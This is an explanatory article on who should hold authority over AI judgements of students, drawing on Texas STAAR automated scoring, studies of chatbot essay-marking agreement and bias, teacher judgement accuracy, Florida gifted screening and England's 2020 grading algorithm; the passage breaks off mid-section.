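# Who decides whether a student's talent is real: human authority over AI assessments of learners

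## What does an AI system judge when it judges a student?

Schools, exam boards and universities use artificial intelligence (AI) software to mark essays, estimate which skills a pupil has acquired, predict who will do well later, flag work that a machine may have written, and tell students in conversation how able they are. Teachers and examiners make most of these judgements too, and when theirs differ from the software's, one of the two has to stand. The *authority to overrule* is the recognised power to replace a system's judgement with one's own, and the access, time and competence to do so. Each use of it is an *override*. Whether a teacher ought to hold this authority depends a good deal on what the software was judging.

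Heather Van Otterloo teaches English at a middle school in Joplin, Missouri, and runs pupils' essays through an AI grading tool. *Is It Ethical to Use AI to Grade?* (Schwartz, 2025) describes the kind of disagreement she has with it. A pupil writing about whether ketchup belongs on hot dogs mentions "Chicago-style", and the tool treats the phrase as a non sequitur. Van Otterloo understands what the pupil meant, because Chicago-style hot dogs customarily come without ketchup. But the tool is right that the paragraph doesn't make the connection, and she has to teach the pupil how to make it.

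### Five kinds of judgement

The most familiar kind of judgment is a mark for a piece of work. In Texas, an automated scoring engine has given the first mark to most written answers on the state test, STAAR, since December 2023. The Austin Chronicle reports that the engine learned from 3,000 essays already scored by people, and that the state pauses it if it fails to reproduce human scores well enough. The Texas Education Agency, which runs the test, describes the scoring as holistic, meaning that each response is marked as a whole against a written rubric. The engine therefore estimates the mark that a trained human scorer would have given, and has no separate standard of good writing. School districts went to court and pointed to the many marks that rose after human rescoring, but this did not persuade Chief Justice Scott Brister. In an opinion quoted in The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas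 ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), he wrote that rescoring shows whether the engine and a human agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right.

A mastery estimate is a learning program's running probability that a learner has acquired a skill, updated after every answer. In an invented example, a program starts at 50% for adding fractions. Its settings allow for a learner with the skill to slip on one question in ten and a learner without it to guess correctly one time in five. A correct answer is then 4.5 times as likely from someone with the skill (0.9 against 0.2), so one correct answer lifts the estimate to about 82% and a second lifts it to about 95%, even if the pupil copied both from a friend.

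Some AI systems predict later success, such as whether an applicant will finish a degree or whether a ten-year-old will cope with an advanced mathematics class. The software compares the learner's record with those of earlier students and reports how similar people fared. Nobody can check such a prediction when it is made. An institution that acts on the prediction can only partly check it later, because it never finds out how the people it turned away would have done.

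An AI system that judges who did the work does not judge the quality of the work. The Wall Street Journal's *The Parents Suing Schools Because Their Kids Got Bad Grades* describes a case in Palo Alto, California, where detection software labelled a tenth-grader's essay on *The Crucible* "76% AI". His teacher let him redo the assignment and gave the second attempt a D, which lowered his final grade to a C. His father sent the district 1,162 pages documenting how the boy had drafted and revised the essay, offered to accept a B, sued, and dropped the suit after some months. The D on the second essay does not establish who wrote the first.

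Chatbots also comment on students' ability in passing, often within feedback on something else. Mei Tan and Lena Phalen, doctoral researchers at Stanford University, asked four language models for feedback on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders, first with no information about the writers and then with randomly assigned descriptions of their gender, race, achievement level, disability or command of English. Sparks (2026) gives an example in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race*. For the same essay, a supposedly high-achieving writer got praise and a suggestion to address counterarguments, while a supposedly struggling one got spelling corrections and one rewritten sentence. The models were not the newest (GPT-4o was one of them), so the size of the effect in current systems is an open question. Still, either comment would partly reflect what someone had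 typed about the student, even if she took it as a verdict on her writing.

In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 19 teachers piloted an AI grading platform. They valued its quick written comments but distrusted its scores. Their preference seems sensible for a draft, where a student can ignore a bad suggestion, but the Stanford result is a reason to check the comments too.

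### Performance, capability and talent

People often confuse three things when they talk about able students. *Performance* is what the learner produced on one occasion. *Capability* is what the learner can do again, on a new task and without help. *Talent* is a forecast of what the learner could become, given time and teaching.

Judging performance requires only the work and a standard. *Who's the Tougher Grader* (Schwartz and Kim, 2025) includes a seventh-grader's short essay against wearing pajamas in public, along with a rubric that two teachers and ChatGPT each filled in. The rubric has rows for claim, reasons, examples, counter-argument, conclusion, organisation and grammar. A stranger could fill in every row, but none covers whether the pupil could do as well next week on another subject.

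Judging a student's capability takes several pieces of work on different tasks, some of them done without help. Examiners often infer it from a single essay anyway, and an automated mark requires more steps of inference. ETS, an American testing organisation, explains that scoring systems often rely on features such as grammar, organisation and word choice because a computer can measure them efficiently. In tasks about argument, those features are often only indirect signs of reasoning. Inferring reasoning from them worked well enough as long as students who wrote clean, well-ordered paragraphs also tended to reason well. Generative AI weakens that inference because a student can now get such paragraphs without doing the reasoning.

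Teachers, by contrast, may be tempted to let what they know of a student influence the mark. According to KQED, Jen Roberts, who teaches English in San Diego, finds the marking tool Writable very accurate for average students but says it sometimes gives strong students lower grades than they deserve and struggling students higher ones. She may well have caught real errors. But Roberts also told Schwartz that every teacher has students who they are sure have a skill but failed to show it on a particular paper. A strong student's weak essay deserves a low mark. A teacher who raises that mark is judging the student's capability instead of their performance, and the gradebook will not show the difference.

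Talent is the hardest to establish because no piece of present work shows it directly. The relevant evidence is about change: how quickly a learner picks up something unfamiliar, how far earlier learners with a similar start went, and what teaching each of them had. A girl who has never studied algebra has no work in it to show, but that is very weak evidence about how well she would do after a year of good lessons. A chatbot that calls a student gifted after reading one good essay is predicting the student's future from a single piece of work.

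### Errors in both directions

A *false positive* is a verdict that a learner has an ability they lack, and a *false negative* is a verdict that they lack an ability they have. For AI detectors, a false positive is a verdict that human work is machine-written, so it is the error that harms an honest student. How far anyone can trust a positive verdict depends on both the test and the *base rate*, the share of the group that has the trait.

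Suppose that 50 of 1,000 learners are exceptional, a base rate of 5%, and that a test identifies 80% of the exceptional learners and correctly classifies 90% of the others as not exceptional.

| | Flagged as exceptional | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptional | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not exceptional | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

If 50 of 1,000 learners are exceptional, a test that identifies 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others will flag 135 learners, of whom only 40, about 30%, are exceptional. The other 95 are false positives from the 950 learners who are not exceptional. If 200 of the 1,000 were exceptional, the same test would flag 240 learners, and 160 of them, or two in three, would be exceptional.

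A teacher with the authority to overrule the test can weed out false positives by reviewing the 135 flagged learners. But the ten learners the test missed are among the 865 whose files she never opens, and to find them she would have to read more than six times as many files.

Human rescoring in Texas has the opposite blind spot. Districts and parents can ask for it, and The Dallas Morning News reported in 2025 that a score could then rise or stay where it was but could not fall. The procedure corrects marks that were too low and leaves every over-generous mark in place. In spring 2026 the state received 64,489 requests to rescore reading tests and raised more than 13,300 scores, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026). It would be a mistake to read this as proof that the engine marks more harshly than people do. Districts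 tend to send in the tests that they expect to go up. And humans had given the original mark in 42% of the raised cases, although only about a quarter of responses go to humans at all. (The engine passes on responses when it reports low confidence, so human scorers may simply get the difficult ones.)

Software can err in either direction. EdSurge's *Can AI Help Teachers With Grading?* (2023) reports that teachers gave 160 argumentative essays an average score of 7.6 on a scale from 4 to 16, while an AI tool gave the same essays an average of 8.8. Schwartz reports that Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS found the reverse when they ran more than 13,000 essays through ChatGPT. On a six-point scale, its scores were 0.9 points lower than those of expert raters for white, Black and Hispanic students, and 1.1 points lower for Asian American students.

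### Levels of human involvement

A person can decide, with the system's assessment as one input. A person can approve each of the system's proposals before it takes effect, or monitor the system's work and step in when something looks wrong. The system may also decide without any person involved.

Jen Roberts, a teacher, makes the final decision on her students' grades, but an AI tool has changed what she decides. She scores a piece of writing, has the tool score it too, and rereads the work when the scores differ. She told Scientific American, in *After teaching for 30 years, Jen Roberts has found an unlikely ally*, that the tool often proposes a higher grade than hers and that on a second look she agrees with it.

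Steven Swanson, an engineering teacher, built his own grading assistant after two days of field trips left him with some 450 ungraded assignments. It could return a grade and a comment to a student before he had seen either. Then a student came to him, happy about an encouraging comment. Swanson recalls in *I Built an AI Grading Tool* (Swanson, 2026) that nothing in the comment was inaccurate, but he had not written or read it. In April 2026 he removed the automatic return, and every draft now waits on a dashboard where he can edit, override or reject it. This is a *human in the loop*, an arrangement in which a person must review an AI system's output before it takes effect. Swanson insists that review means checking the student's work against the rubric and owning the result, though the records would look the same if he only glanced at the score before clicking "approve".

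In 2020, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposed that the level of human involvement should depend on how much harm a mistake can do. *Teacher in the Loop* (2022), a training resource from the French computer science institute Inria, describes the scheme. Software that marks high-stakes exams or diagnoses a learning disability should only make recommendations, and an educator should decide whether they take effect. For a platform that suggests the next exercise, a teacher only needs to keep an overview. A low-risk app that children use outside school needs no teacher. Under this scheme, a person should check every script in a Texas test that can send a pupil to remedial classes. In practice, most of the scoring engine's marks stand unless somebody asks for a rescore.

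### What real authority requires

A person needs more than an override button to have authority over an AI system. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes that a person is effective in overseeing a system if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. In the plainer terms of *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the overseer must be able to influence the system, know enough about it and about the consequences of stepping in, act autonomously while keeping her attention on the task, and want to do the job well. For a teacher reviewing a machine's mark, these conditions translate into five practical needs.

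A teacher needs to see the work itself. Swanson's tool has docked points a few times for work it missed, almost always because a screenshot had cut off the edge of the page or the writing was too faint. He could restore the points because the students came to him and he looked at their work. In Massachusetts, too, a scoring error in the state tests was discovered because a teacher read her pupils' essays.

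A person who reviews an AI system's assessment of a student needs the power to change it. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, lists criteria for meaningful human involvement. Under these criteria, the reviewer must have discretion and authority to alter the decision, and must act before the organisation applies it to the person. Occasional spot checks are not sufficient, because they leave some decisions unchecked.

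Good oversight arrangements tend to fail when people lack time. Roberts has had 180 students at once. At five minutes an essay, reading one assignment takes fifteen hours, and she says she only samples the software's feedback. Haste also makes automation bias more likely, which is the tendency to accept a system's output even when available evidence contradicts it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) include available time and resources among the organisational conditions of oversight. They warn that a badly designed arrangement can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

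Competence means knowing the subject and the software's weak points, and a teaching post does not guarantee either. The Research Schools Network, in an account favourable to one AI marking tool, attributes the biggest errors to human bias, particularly over handwriting. Roberts readily admits that she is sometimes the one who is wrong.

Finally, reviewers of an AI system's decisions need to be confident that nobody will punish them for overriding it, a requirement the ICO set out as early as 2019, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2019). Having to justify an override can itself be a penalty. A teacher who must justify every departure from the software's mark, but never has to justify agreeing with it, will probably learn to agree. In Texas, the deterrent is a $50 fee for a rescore that leaves the mark unchanged. Ben Jones, the principal of a Dallas high school where most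 pupils come from low-income families, told The Dallas Morning News that parents there were unlikely to risk the money on a rescore. The district took that risk for them in 2025 and submitted 59 of the school's tests. Twenty-two came back with higher scores, and seven students went from failing English to passing it.

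## How accurately do teachers and AI systems judge ability?

The authority to overrule an AI system is most useful when the person who has it judges at least some things better than the system does. Researchers have mostly tested teachers' judgement by asking a teacher to rate her pupils' attainment, giving the pupils a standardised test, and calculating the correlation between ratings and scores. The correlation is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly.

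Südkamp, Kaiser and Möller pooled 75 studies in 2012 and found a mean correlation of 0.63 between teachers' ratings and students' test scores, with a median of 0.53. Kaufmann, in *Teachers' judgment accuracy* (2024), combined those studies with older and newer ones, 122 in all with 85,878 students, and found a correlation of 0.58. It rose to 0.65 when she corrected for the imperfect reliability of ratings and tests. Teachers judged language and mathematics about equally well. Results varied a good deal between studies, and Südkamp and her colleagues found that teachers were more accurate when they knew which test the researchers would use.

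If ratings and scores both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.58 means that a teacher will put two randomly chosen pupils in the right order about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Picking out the very best pupils is harder. Of the 5% of pupils she rates highest, only about three in ten will be among the 5% with the highest scores.

Teachers judge general ability less accurately than attainment. *Accuracy of teachers' judgments of students' cognitive abilities* (Machts, Kaiser and colleagues, 2016) combined 33 studies of how well teachers judged intelligence, giftedness, creativity and other cognitive abilities. It found a mean correlation of 0.43 between teachers' judgments and students' measured abilities. By the same arithmetic, about one in five of the pupils a teacher ranked in the top 5% would actually be in the top 5%.

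These figures can understate teachers' accuracy because they treat the test score as the truth. A teacher who correctly rates a boy above his score, knowing he had flu on the day of the test, is counted as less accurate. The figures can also overstate accuracy, because a correlation mainly measures whether teachers rank pupils in the right order. A teacher who rated every pupil a full grade too high would have the same correlation as one who rated them all correctly.

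### Whom teachers overlook

Correlations don't show which pupils teachers tend to miss. A large school district in Florida provided better evidence on this when it began testing every second-grader for its gifted programme in spring 2005.

Until then, children usually entered the programme after a teacher or parent referred them. A psychologist gave each referred child an IQ test, and the district made the final decision from the score, a checklist and the views of parents and teachers. State law required an IQ of 130, or 116 for pupils who were still learning English or who qualified for free or reduced-price school lunches. Even with the lower threshold, Black and Hispanic pupils made up 28% of the district's gifted third-graders, compared with 60% of all its pupils. Thirteen ordinary elementary schools had no gifted third-graders.

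Under the new scheme, every second-grader took an in-class non-verbal reasoning test lasting less than an hour, and high scorers became eligible for the full IQ test. Teachers and parents could still refer children as before, and the IQ thresholds didn't change. *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students* (Card and Giuliano, 2016) compared the two year groups before the change with the two after it, about 78,000 pupils at 140 schools. The share of pupils classified as gifted rose from 3.3% to 5.5%. After adjustment for an existing trend, the odds of being identified rose by 174% for disadvantaged pupils, 118% for Hispanic pupils and 74% for Black pupils. For white pupils they rose by 12%, which is within the margin of error.

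Among disadvantaged pupils, the newly found children had almost the same average IQ as those teachers would have found anyway. One in five of the newly found children scored 130 or more, enough to qualify without the lower threshold. However, they scored about a third of a standard deviation lower on the state's reading and mathematics tests. Teachers may have judged these children's performance correctly, since their schoolwork was good without being outstanding, but the adults around them seem to have wrongly treated that performance as the measure of their capability.

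The district suspended screening in 2010, after budget cuts, and by 2011 the gifted share had returned to its original level. So teachers had apparently not learned to spot the pupils the test had identified.

The screening test changed which pupils the psychologists assessed, but it didn't decide anything by itself. People also kept their discretion after the IQ test. In the screened year groups, 6.4% of disadvantaged third-graders had a qualifying IQ on record, but the district classified only 4.3% as gifted. For other pupils, the figures were 7.7% and 6.6%. Teachers' views, the checklist or families turning down a place may explain part of the difference.

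Card and Giuliano caution that they studied a single district. It used a non-verbal test, set a lower threshold for disadvantaged pupils and relied more heavily on IQ than is usual. A district without those features might find fewer new pupils.

National data also show racial gaps in entry to gifted programmes. The federal Early Childhood Longitudinal Study followed American children who were in kindergarten in 1998–99. In public schools with a gifted programme, the odds of entering it were 47% lower for Hispanic pupils than for white pupils and 66% lower for Black pupils. Differences in test scores account for practically all of the Hispanic gap but not the Black one. Among pupils with equal test scores and similar backgrounds, teachers and schools, a white pupil had a 6.2% chance of entering a gifted programme by the next survey, compared with 2.8% for a Black pupil.

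The teacher's race also mattered in reading. Black pupils with a Black teacher had a 6.2% chance of entering a gifted reading programme, against 2.1% for otherwise similar Black pupils with a teacher of another race. There was no such difference in mathematics. The most obvious explanation is that some teachers fail to see ability in Black children, but the data record placements, not referrals, and can't rule out other explanations. Black parents may find it easier to ask a Black teacher about the programme, and schools that employ more Black teachers may run their programmes differently.

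### How closely AI marks match human marks

In the ETS experiment mentioned earlier, GPT-4o marked school essays about a point lower than expert raters did. According to FutureEd's *New Evidence Affirms Teachers Should Go Slow Using AI to Grade Essays*, the human raters gave the top mark to 732 of the 13,121 essays, while GPT-4o gave it to three.

Later studies have found mixed results for AI marking in general and fairly discouraging results for how it treats the best work. From the ETS study alone, it would be reasonable to guess that the problem was temporary, because GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and the researchers showed it no marked examples first.

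Most of these studies report quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a statistic that compares the disagreements between two markers with those expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a difference of two marks counts four times as much as a difference of one. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Testing organisations usually look for at least 0.70 between a machine and a human.

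Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, collected 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. Agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, with many values below 0.70. Within one study, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the instructions and the set of essays. Some researchers reported only their best result, so a teacher who writes her own instructions will probably get lower agreement, typically, than the published values suggest.

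Agreement also tended to be higher on well-known public collections of essays than on ordinary classroom work. The public essays, and perhaps their marks, may have been in the models' training data. Most of the evidence in the synthesis is about models that are now old, with GPT-4 featured in 32 of the studies and GPT-3.5 in 22. Only three studies clearly dealt with elementary school pupils.

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested more recent models on real coursework and exam answers. In March 2026 they had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments that staff at Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham had already marked for the students' degrees. They tried 27 versions of the instructions on a fifth of the assignments, chose the best version for each model, and reported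 results for the remaining assignments.

The highest quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure of agreement with the human markers, was 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan. At Manchester Metropolitan, no model or combination of models put more than 37% of assignments in the same degree class as the human markers. No model was best at all three universities. Giving the models the university's full marking criteria did not improve any model's marks and made Gemini's clearly worse.

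All three models gave marks closer to the middle of the range than human markers did. When human markers placed two assignments ten points apart, the models placed them only 2.5 to 3 points apart on average. The models underrated the strongest students, giving first-class work (70 and above) about 12 points less than human markers had, and overrated the weakest, giving work below 50 about 12 points more. For work that human markers had put between 60 and 64, the models were still off by nearly four points on average, but their marks were less than two points too low overall because errors in the two directions partly cancelled out.

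Some of this squeezing would happen with a second human marker too. An essay's very high mark is partly due to luck in who marked it, so another marker will on average place it nearer the middle. Studies of UK psychology degrees cited by Corsi and colleagues found correlations between first and second markers of 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory courses. If the two markers spread their marks equally widely, a ten-point gap in the first marker's marks would shrink to between 4.7 and 9.3 points in the second's. The models' 2.5 to 3 points is well below that range.

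Averaging the marks from three models did little to fix the problem, because the models tended to be wrong about the same assignments. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. If a teacher checks one chatbot's mark with a second chatbot and they agree, that is therefore only weak evidence that the mark is right.

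The study covered one subject, the students had volunteered their work, and the models saw no marked examples. A system built for a single exam and trained on thousands of students' answers, as in Texas, may do better. But a lecturer who pastes an essay into a general chatbot is doing roughly what Corsi and colleagues tested.

### Different errors for different groups

GPT-4o's extra deduction for Asian American students in the ETS experiment could reflect their high scores rather than a reaction to their ethnicity, which neither the model nor the human raters knew. These students were the strongest writers in the collection, with an average human score of 4.3 against 3.7 overall. A marker that rarely gives high scores will lower the scores of the strongest group the most.

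The machine's low marks for the best essays may not fully explain the differences between groups. If they did, groups with lower average scores should have lost less than groups with higher ones, but white, Black and Hispanic students all lost about the same. Comparing the machine's marks across groups for essays that human raters scored the same would settle the question.

Older scoring systems have erred in the opposite direction. A 2012 study found that ETS's e-rater engine gave inflated scores to test-takers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong on the TOEFL English test. According to FutureEd, some of them may have memorised well-built paragraphs, which human raters easily recognised as off-topic. ETS uses e-rater alongside human scores for real exams. In 2021, a system that used the language model BERT also scored Asian American students' answers on a reading test higher than people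 did.

A new system may therefore treat groups differently from the last one. Corsi and colleagues also cite research from 2024 and 2025 in which AI scores varied with students' gender, race and first language, which a model can sometimes infer from the writing. The differences were largest when the model inferred these correctly. Removing names from essays is therefore sensible but may not be enough to prevent such differences.

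### Agreement is not validity

An assessment is *valid* if its marks reflect the ability it is supposed to measure. Agreement with human marks is some evidence of validity, but a system can agree closely with people while measuring something else.

If the longer essays in a large batch are usually better, a program that scores them by counting words will agree with human markers reasonably well. Nobody could tell from the agreement alone how the program worked. But pupils who found out could raise their scores by adding words without improving the argument. Researchers raised versions of this worry about scoring engines long before chatbots existed.

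Corsi and colleagues looked for something similar in the chatbots' marks. They measured 33 features of each assignment, such as its length, range of vocabulary and sentence complexity. The human marks correlated reliably with five of them, and the average of the models' marks with 20. This suggests that the models are more likely than a lecturer to mark down a student with good ideas and plain prose. It doesn't prove that the models were marking style, because averaging removes noise and makes correlations easier to detect. At Nottingham, the difference between the human and model marks also largely disappeared.

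A university that judges an AI system only by QWK can end up choosing less accurate marks, because agreement can improve while the average error grows. Claude Opus 4.6 marked too low on average, and adding about four points to all its marks raised its QWK from 0.393 to 0.459 and cut its average error from 7.4 points to 6.7. The researchers then stretched its marks to match the spread of the human ones. QWK rose again, to 0.491, but the average error rose to 7.6 points, higher than the original 7.4.

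Low agreement with human markers can also understate a machine's accuracy. If two human markers' scores correlate at only 0.47, an imaginary marker who always gave the true mark would correlate with either of them at about 0.69, the square root of 0.47. GPT-5.4's ranking of the Cambridge assignments correlated with the human ranking at 0.67. This doesn't show that its marking is nearly perfect, because the Cambridge marks had gone through moderation and are probably more reliable than one person's. But measuring how closely a machine agrees with human markers can't show that it marks better than they do.

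In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a 2026 working paper for Ofqual, England's exams regulator, Williamson argues that agreement with human marks is not enough to show that an AI system marks well. The evidence needed depends on whether the system is meant to predict the marks humans would give, reproduce human marking with its flaws, complement it, or improve on it. If the aim is to improve on human marking, some disagreement is a good sign, and someone has to read the scripts to see which mark was right.

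Williamson also distinguishes where bias can come from. A system trained on human marks can learn the markers' prejudices. A general chatbot that has never seen those marks can't learn them that way, but it may bring others from the rest of its training data. With an older kind of engine, which scores features that its designers chose, experts can trace exactly how it produced a mark. With chatbots and other systems built on deep learning they can't, so they have to investigate whether the mark rests on the right features of the work. She concludes that there is no general case yet for the validity of AI marking in high-stakes exams, and that evidence has to come from the particular qualification. (Ofqual doesn't allow AI as the sole marker anyway.)

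### Why unusual work is the hard case

Excellent work and unusual work overlap, but they aren't the same. A system can fail on unusual work with little effect on its published accuracy. Suppose one essay in a hundred takes an approach that hardly any other student takes, and a scoring engine is wrong by three marks on each of them. These errors add only 0.03 of a mark to its average error, so a company that tunes the engine to reduce average error has almost no reason to fix them.

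Training can also push a system's marks toward the average. A system with little information about an essay's quality minimizes its squared error by guessing the average mark. An engine trained to minimize that error will therefore give middling marks to work unlike anything in its training set, which is reasonable overall but bad for a student who did something original. This explanation fits engines trained on human marks better than chatbots, which were not trained on the three universities' marks. It is less clear why the chatbots' marks fell in a narrow range. Corsi and colleagues explicitly told them to resist this tendency, but none of them improved.

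Human markers find unusual work difficult too. Williamson notes that open tasks, which students can answer in many ways, are harder for examiners to mark consistently. But an examiner who is puzzled by a script can stop, look something up or ask a colleague. The teacher in Joplin knew about Chicago-style hot dogs and could understand what her pupil meant. A chatbot might know about them too, but researchers in the 2026 study found the models' reported confidence uninformative, so it was little help in identifying doubtful cases.

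Unusual work can also look good when it is poor. The memorised paragraphs in the TOEFL essays had the vocabulary and organisation of strong answers but did not address the question. For a school looking for talent, mistaking such work for ability matters as much as overlooking original work.

### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, which combine a few recorded facts in a fixed way. The rules usually did as well or better. Grove and colleagues reached much the same conclusion in 2000 from a far larger set of studies of health and behaviour. Kaufmann cites several meta-analyses in which statistical prediction tended to be more accurate than human judgement in a range of fields.

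Consistency is a large part of the explanation. Kaufmann describes a framework called the lens model, which splits the accuracy of a judgement into parts. In a simplified form, which leaves out any non-linear use of the information:

accuracy = knowledge × predictability × consistency

*Knowledge* is how closely the judge's weighting of the facts matches their actual relation to the outcome. *Predictability* is how well anyone could predict the outcome from those facts, and *consistency* is how steadily the judge applies her own policy. An invented teacher with values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 would have an accuracy of about 0.50, the product of the three. A formula that always weighed the same facts as she does would have a consistency of 1 and an accuracy of 0.63. It would be more accurate only because it applied her policy every time, whereas she may get tired or read one file more generously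 because the previous one was poor.

This is a serious argument against letting people overrule predictions at will, but it depends on two conditions that forecasts of talent often don't meet.

A formula can be fitted and compared with an expert's judgment only if someone has measured the outcome that matters. First-year grades meet this condition reasonably well, at least for the applicants a university admitted. It is not met when predicting who could become a good mathematician, because the result is decades away and depends on who gets taught. Institutions tend to substitute something they can measure now.

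In Florida the substitute was an IQ threshold, and there is evidence that it excluded children who would have gained from the programme. The economist Susan Dynarski, in an article excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, identifies the district as Broward County. Its schools rarely had enough gifted children to fill a class, so they gave the spare seats to pupils with high scores on the district's standardised test. These pupils hadn't met the gifted standard, so even a formula that predicted IQ perfectly would have excluded them. Yet they made large, lasting gains in reading and mathematics, especially the Black and Hispanic pupils.

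A rule based on past applicants also needs fairly stable conditions, because it works only if a given record still means what it used to. Generative AI has changed what a polished essay reveals about its writer. Schools change too. When a weak school gets a new head of mathematics, its former pupils can become a poor guide to its present ones. England faced this problem when it calculated grades for cancelled exams in 2020.

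Meehl himself described a situation in which a person should depart from the rule. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer has just learned that he has broken his leg. Similar cases are common in schools. When a girl's marks collapse in the term she starts caring for her father, her teacher knows why, but the system receives only attainment data, which show the collapse and not the reason. However, teachers can also persuade themselves that a favourite pupil has extenuating circumstances when he simply hasn't done the work.

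### What each judge sees

A teacher has usually watched a pupil learn over several months. She may know how much help he had with an essay, what he said in the discussion before he wrote it, and whether it is much better than what he wrote in September. If talent shows in how quickly someone picks up unfamiliar things, she is one of the few people who can observe it. An AI system that receives only the finished essay can't recover any of this, however capable it is.

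But a teacher sees few pupils, often from only one school. If that school has had no gifted pupils for two years, she has little to compare a promising child with. She also can't easily notice how her standards drift between the first essay in a pile and the last. When Corsi and colleagues had the models re-mark 165 assignments five times, the marks hardly changed. Software can also apply the same standard to every pupil in a district, including those no adult has thought to put forward, though it will do this even if the standard is poor.

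Teachers and AI systems are likely to miss some of the same able children. In Florida, screening found disadvantaged pupils whose attainment was lower than that of the pupils teachers were already referring. An AI system that marked their schoolwork would have had the same good but unremarkable work to assess, and a teacher checking its marks would have given a second opinion on the same evidence. Screening found these pupils by giving every child a new task, regardless of what anyone expected of them.

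## What happened when an algorithm, or a teacher, had the last word?

England has tried both arrangements, each on a whole year group. A statistical model determined most final A-level grades for four days in August 2020, and teachers determined them in 2021. A-levels are the exams that most English university applicants take at 18, usually in three subjects, with grades from A* to E and U for a fail.

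The government cancelled the 2020 exams on 18 March because of the coronavirus. Research Live's *Using statistical models for exam results ‘impossible task’, says Ofqual chair* (2020) reports that Ofqual had first advised holding the exams with students spaced apart. The education secretary chose calculated grades instead, and directed Ofqual to keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years as far as possible.

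Ofqual's model was a fixed series of calculations on past results, which a person could have done on a spreadsheet given enough time, not an AI system in the modern sense. It used none of the students' work. In *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, the Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics watchdog, notes that people use "statistical model" and "artificial intelligence" interchangeably, and considers that its findings apply to both. That seems right for questions about who can correct a result and when. But the episode doesn't show how well a current AI system marks essays, because there were no exam essays to mark in 2020.

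### How the model set a grade

Schools submitted the grade they estimated each student would most likely have got in each subject, and ranked the students within each grade. Ofqual wanted the ranks because teachers are better at ordering students than at predicting their grades. In earlier studies, about a third of teachers' estimated grades were too high and a sixth were too low.

In *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), Ofqual works through the calculation for an example school. The calculation has five steps, slightly simplified here.

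1. Take the school's past results in the subject. Over three years the example school had 89 students, and 6.7% of them got an A*.
2. Work out what those students would have got if they had done as well as students across the country with similar results in their GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. The answer is 5.2% A*s.
3. Do the same for the 2020 students. The answer is 6.5%, so this year's group looks slightly stronger.
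4. Add the difference to the school's past share, scaled down because some students have no GCSE record on file. In the example the scaling factor is 0.89:

   6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2) = 7.9% A*s

5. Hand out the grades in rank order. The school has 35 students in 2020, and 7.9% of 35 is 2.8, so the three students ranked highest get an A*.

The exam boards then put students from all schools on one artificial mark scale and set national grade boundaries on it. This raised or lowered the grades of some students near a boundary.

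In the example, the student ranked 35th gets a U because a few of the school's earlier students had failed. Her teachers might have given her a D, but in a class of this size their grade affected her result only through her place in the ranking.

Ofqual had considered giving teachers' grades more weight but had serious reasons not to. Schools had no common standard, so a student with a cautious teacher would have lost out to an equally good student with a generous one. The grades were also very high overall, and would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9% and the share of grades at A or above from 25.2% to 37.7%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had estimated how students would do on a good day. Each estimate may be defensible, but in a real exam season some students have a bad day, and teachers can't predict which students will.

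### Why small classes were different

In a class of four, each student is 25% of the results, so past percentages are a very weak guide to how the next four students will do. Ofqual therefore gave teachers' grades more weight in small classes.

It measured size by the harmonic mean of the number of students entered this year and the total number in the past data, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller number. With 8 students this year and 24 over the previous three, the harmonic mean is 12. The school's own grades were used if the mean was below 5, and the model's if it was above 15. In between, the two were blended on a sliding scale, so at 12 the teachers' spread of grades got 30% of the weight and the model's got 70%. A school that was new to a subject kept its own grades.

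This was statistically sensible, but it meant that whether a teacher's judgement counted depended on how many people had taken the course. Latin classes were small in 72% of the schools that entered students for it, compared with 8% for psychology. Among students with GCSE records, the share of Latin grades at A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than the statistical prediction, compared with 0.5 points in psychology. Of the students who took both mathematics and further mathematics, 3.1% got a higher grade in further mathematics, the harder subject, up from 0.2% in 2019. Ofqual attributed the change to the smaller classes in further mathematics.

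The share of grades at A or above also rose by different amounts across types of school. Compared with 2019, it was up 4.7 percentage points at independent (fee-paying) schools, 2.0 at comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual regarded such differences as normal from year to year, but class size probably explains part of them, since independent schools tend to teach small groups and colleges large ones.

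### How many grades the model lowered

The final calculation lowered 39.1% of teachers' A-level grades, or about 281,000 of 718,276, and raised 2.2%. Most of the cuts were by one grade, but about 25,000 were by two or more.

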